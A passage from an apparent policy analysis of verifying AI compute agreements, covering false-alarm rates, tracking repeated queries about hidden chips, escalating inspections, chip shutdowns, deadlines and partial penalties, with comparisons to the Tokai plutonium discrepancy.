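The figure for inspections assumes that the recount has its own 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors. A recount with the same faulty meter would repeat the error. The recount should also be more precise than the original balance. If the verifier tests for a diversion of 2.93 sigma twice with equal precision, the chance that both tests detect it is 81%, down from 90% for one test, so almost a fifth of such diversions would escape. If the recount halves sigma, it will almost never miss a diversion of that size, and the overall chance of detection stays at about 90%.

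Shipley had a similar idea in 1979. The accounting system would grade each alarm by how rarely it would occur with honest data, instead of using a single threshold. The grades ran from A, for alarms expected 0.5% to 1% of the time, to F, for those expected less than one time in 100,000. An inspector could then see from the grade whether a result warranted a telephone call or a visit.

Several minor queries can together be evidence of hidden chips. An honest site has less than a 1% chance of receiving five or more in a year, while a site that steadily hides 1,000 of its 100,000 chips has an 84% chance. The verifier should therefore record every query, including those with a plausible answer, because otherwise an operator could explain away one small discrepancy after another.

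*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns about cheats who blame malfunctions, but it also warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate violation. The draft calls for tests that identify the typical false positives before deployment, and for an agreed procedure that ends by attributing the anomaly to either technical error or malice. The tests are realistic, but a procedure that ends in an attribution may not be, because some discrepancies will remain unexplained even after an inspection, as 59 kg of plutonium did at Tokai.

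Later steps reveal more of the operator's secrets. Baker and colleagues would let the compliance tests release more information than a yes or no, then let more people examine the declarations, starting with the operator's own staff. As a last resort, the verifier would read the operator's code. A rival state might therefore welcome false alarms as a way to learn those secrets. It shouldn't be able to trigger a code inspection alone, or with a measurement that the other side can't repeat.

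In extreme cases the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per GPU-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, pausing 100,000 H100s for a week would cost about $34 million, before counting lost customers. That is too much for a slightly high remainder, but it may be justified if a spot check finds what looks like a banned training run, because 2,000 chips could finish the run while the two sides were still exchanging letters.

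A breach of a research cap leaves more time to investigate. If the query, recount and inspection together take a month, a company that hides 3% of its compute gains four or five days of research. Each step still needs a deadline, because disputes can last much longer. The dispute over the Tokai fuel factory lasted more than two years after it became public, and a delay that long would give the same company almost four months of research.

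For cases that remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or applying it with some probability, so that an operator can't build a large violation out of several doubtful ones. This would strengthen deterrence, but it would also punish some honest operators. A partial penalty should therefore require a pattern of discrepancies that remains after a recount. The regime should refund the penalty if later calibration shows that the verifier's measurements were biased, as the American estimates of Soviet test yields were.
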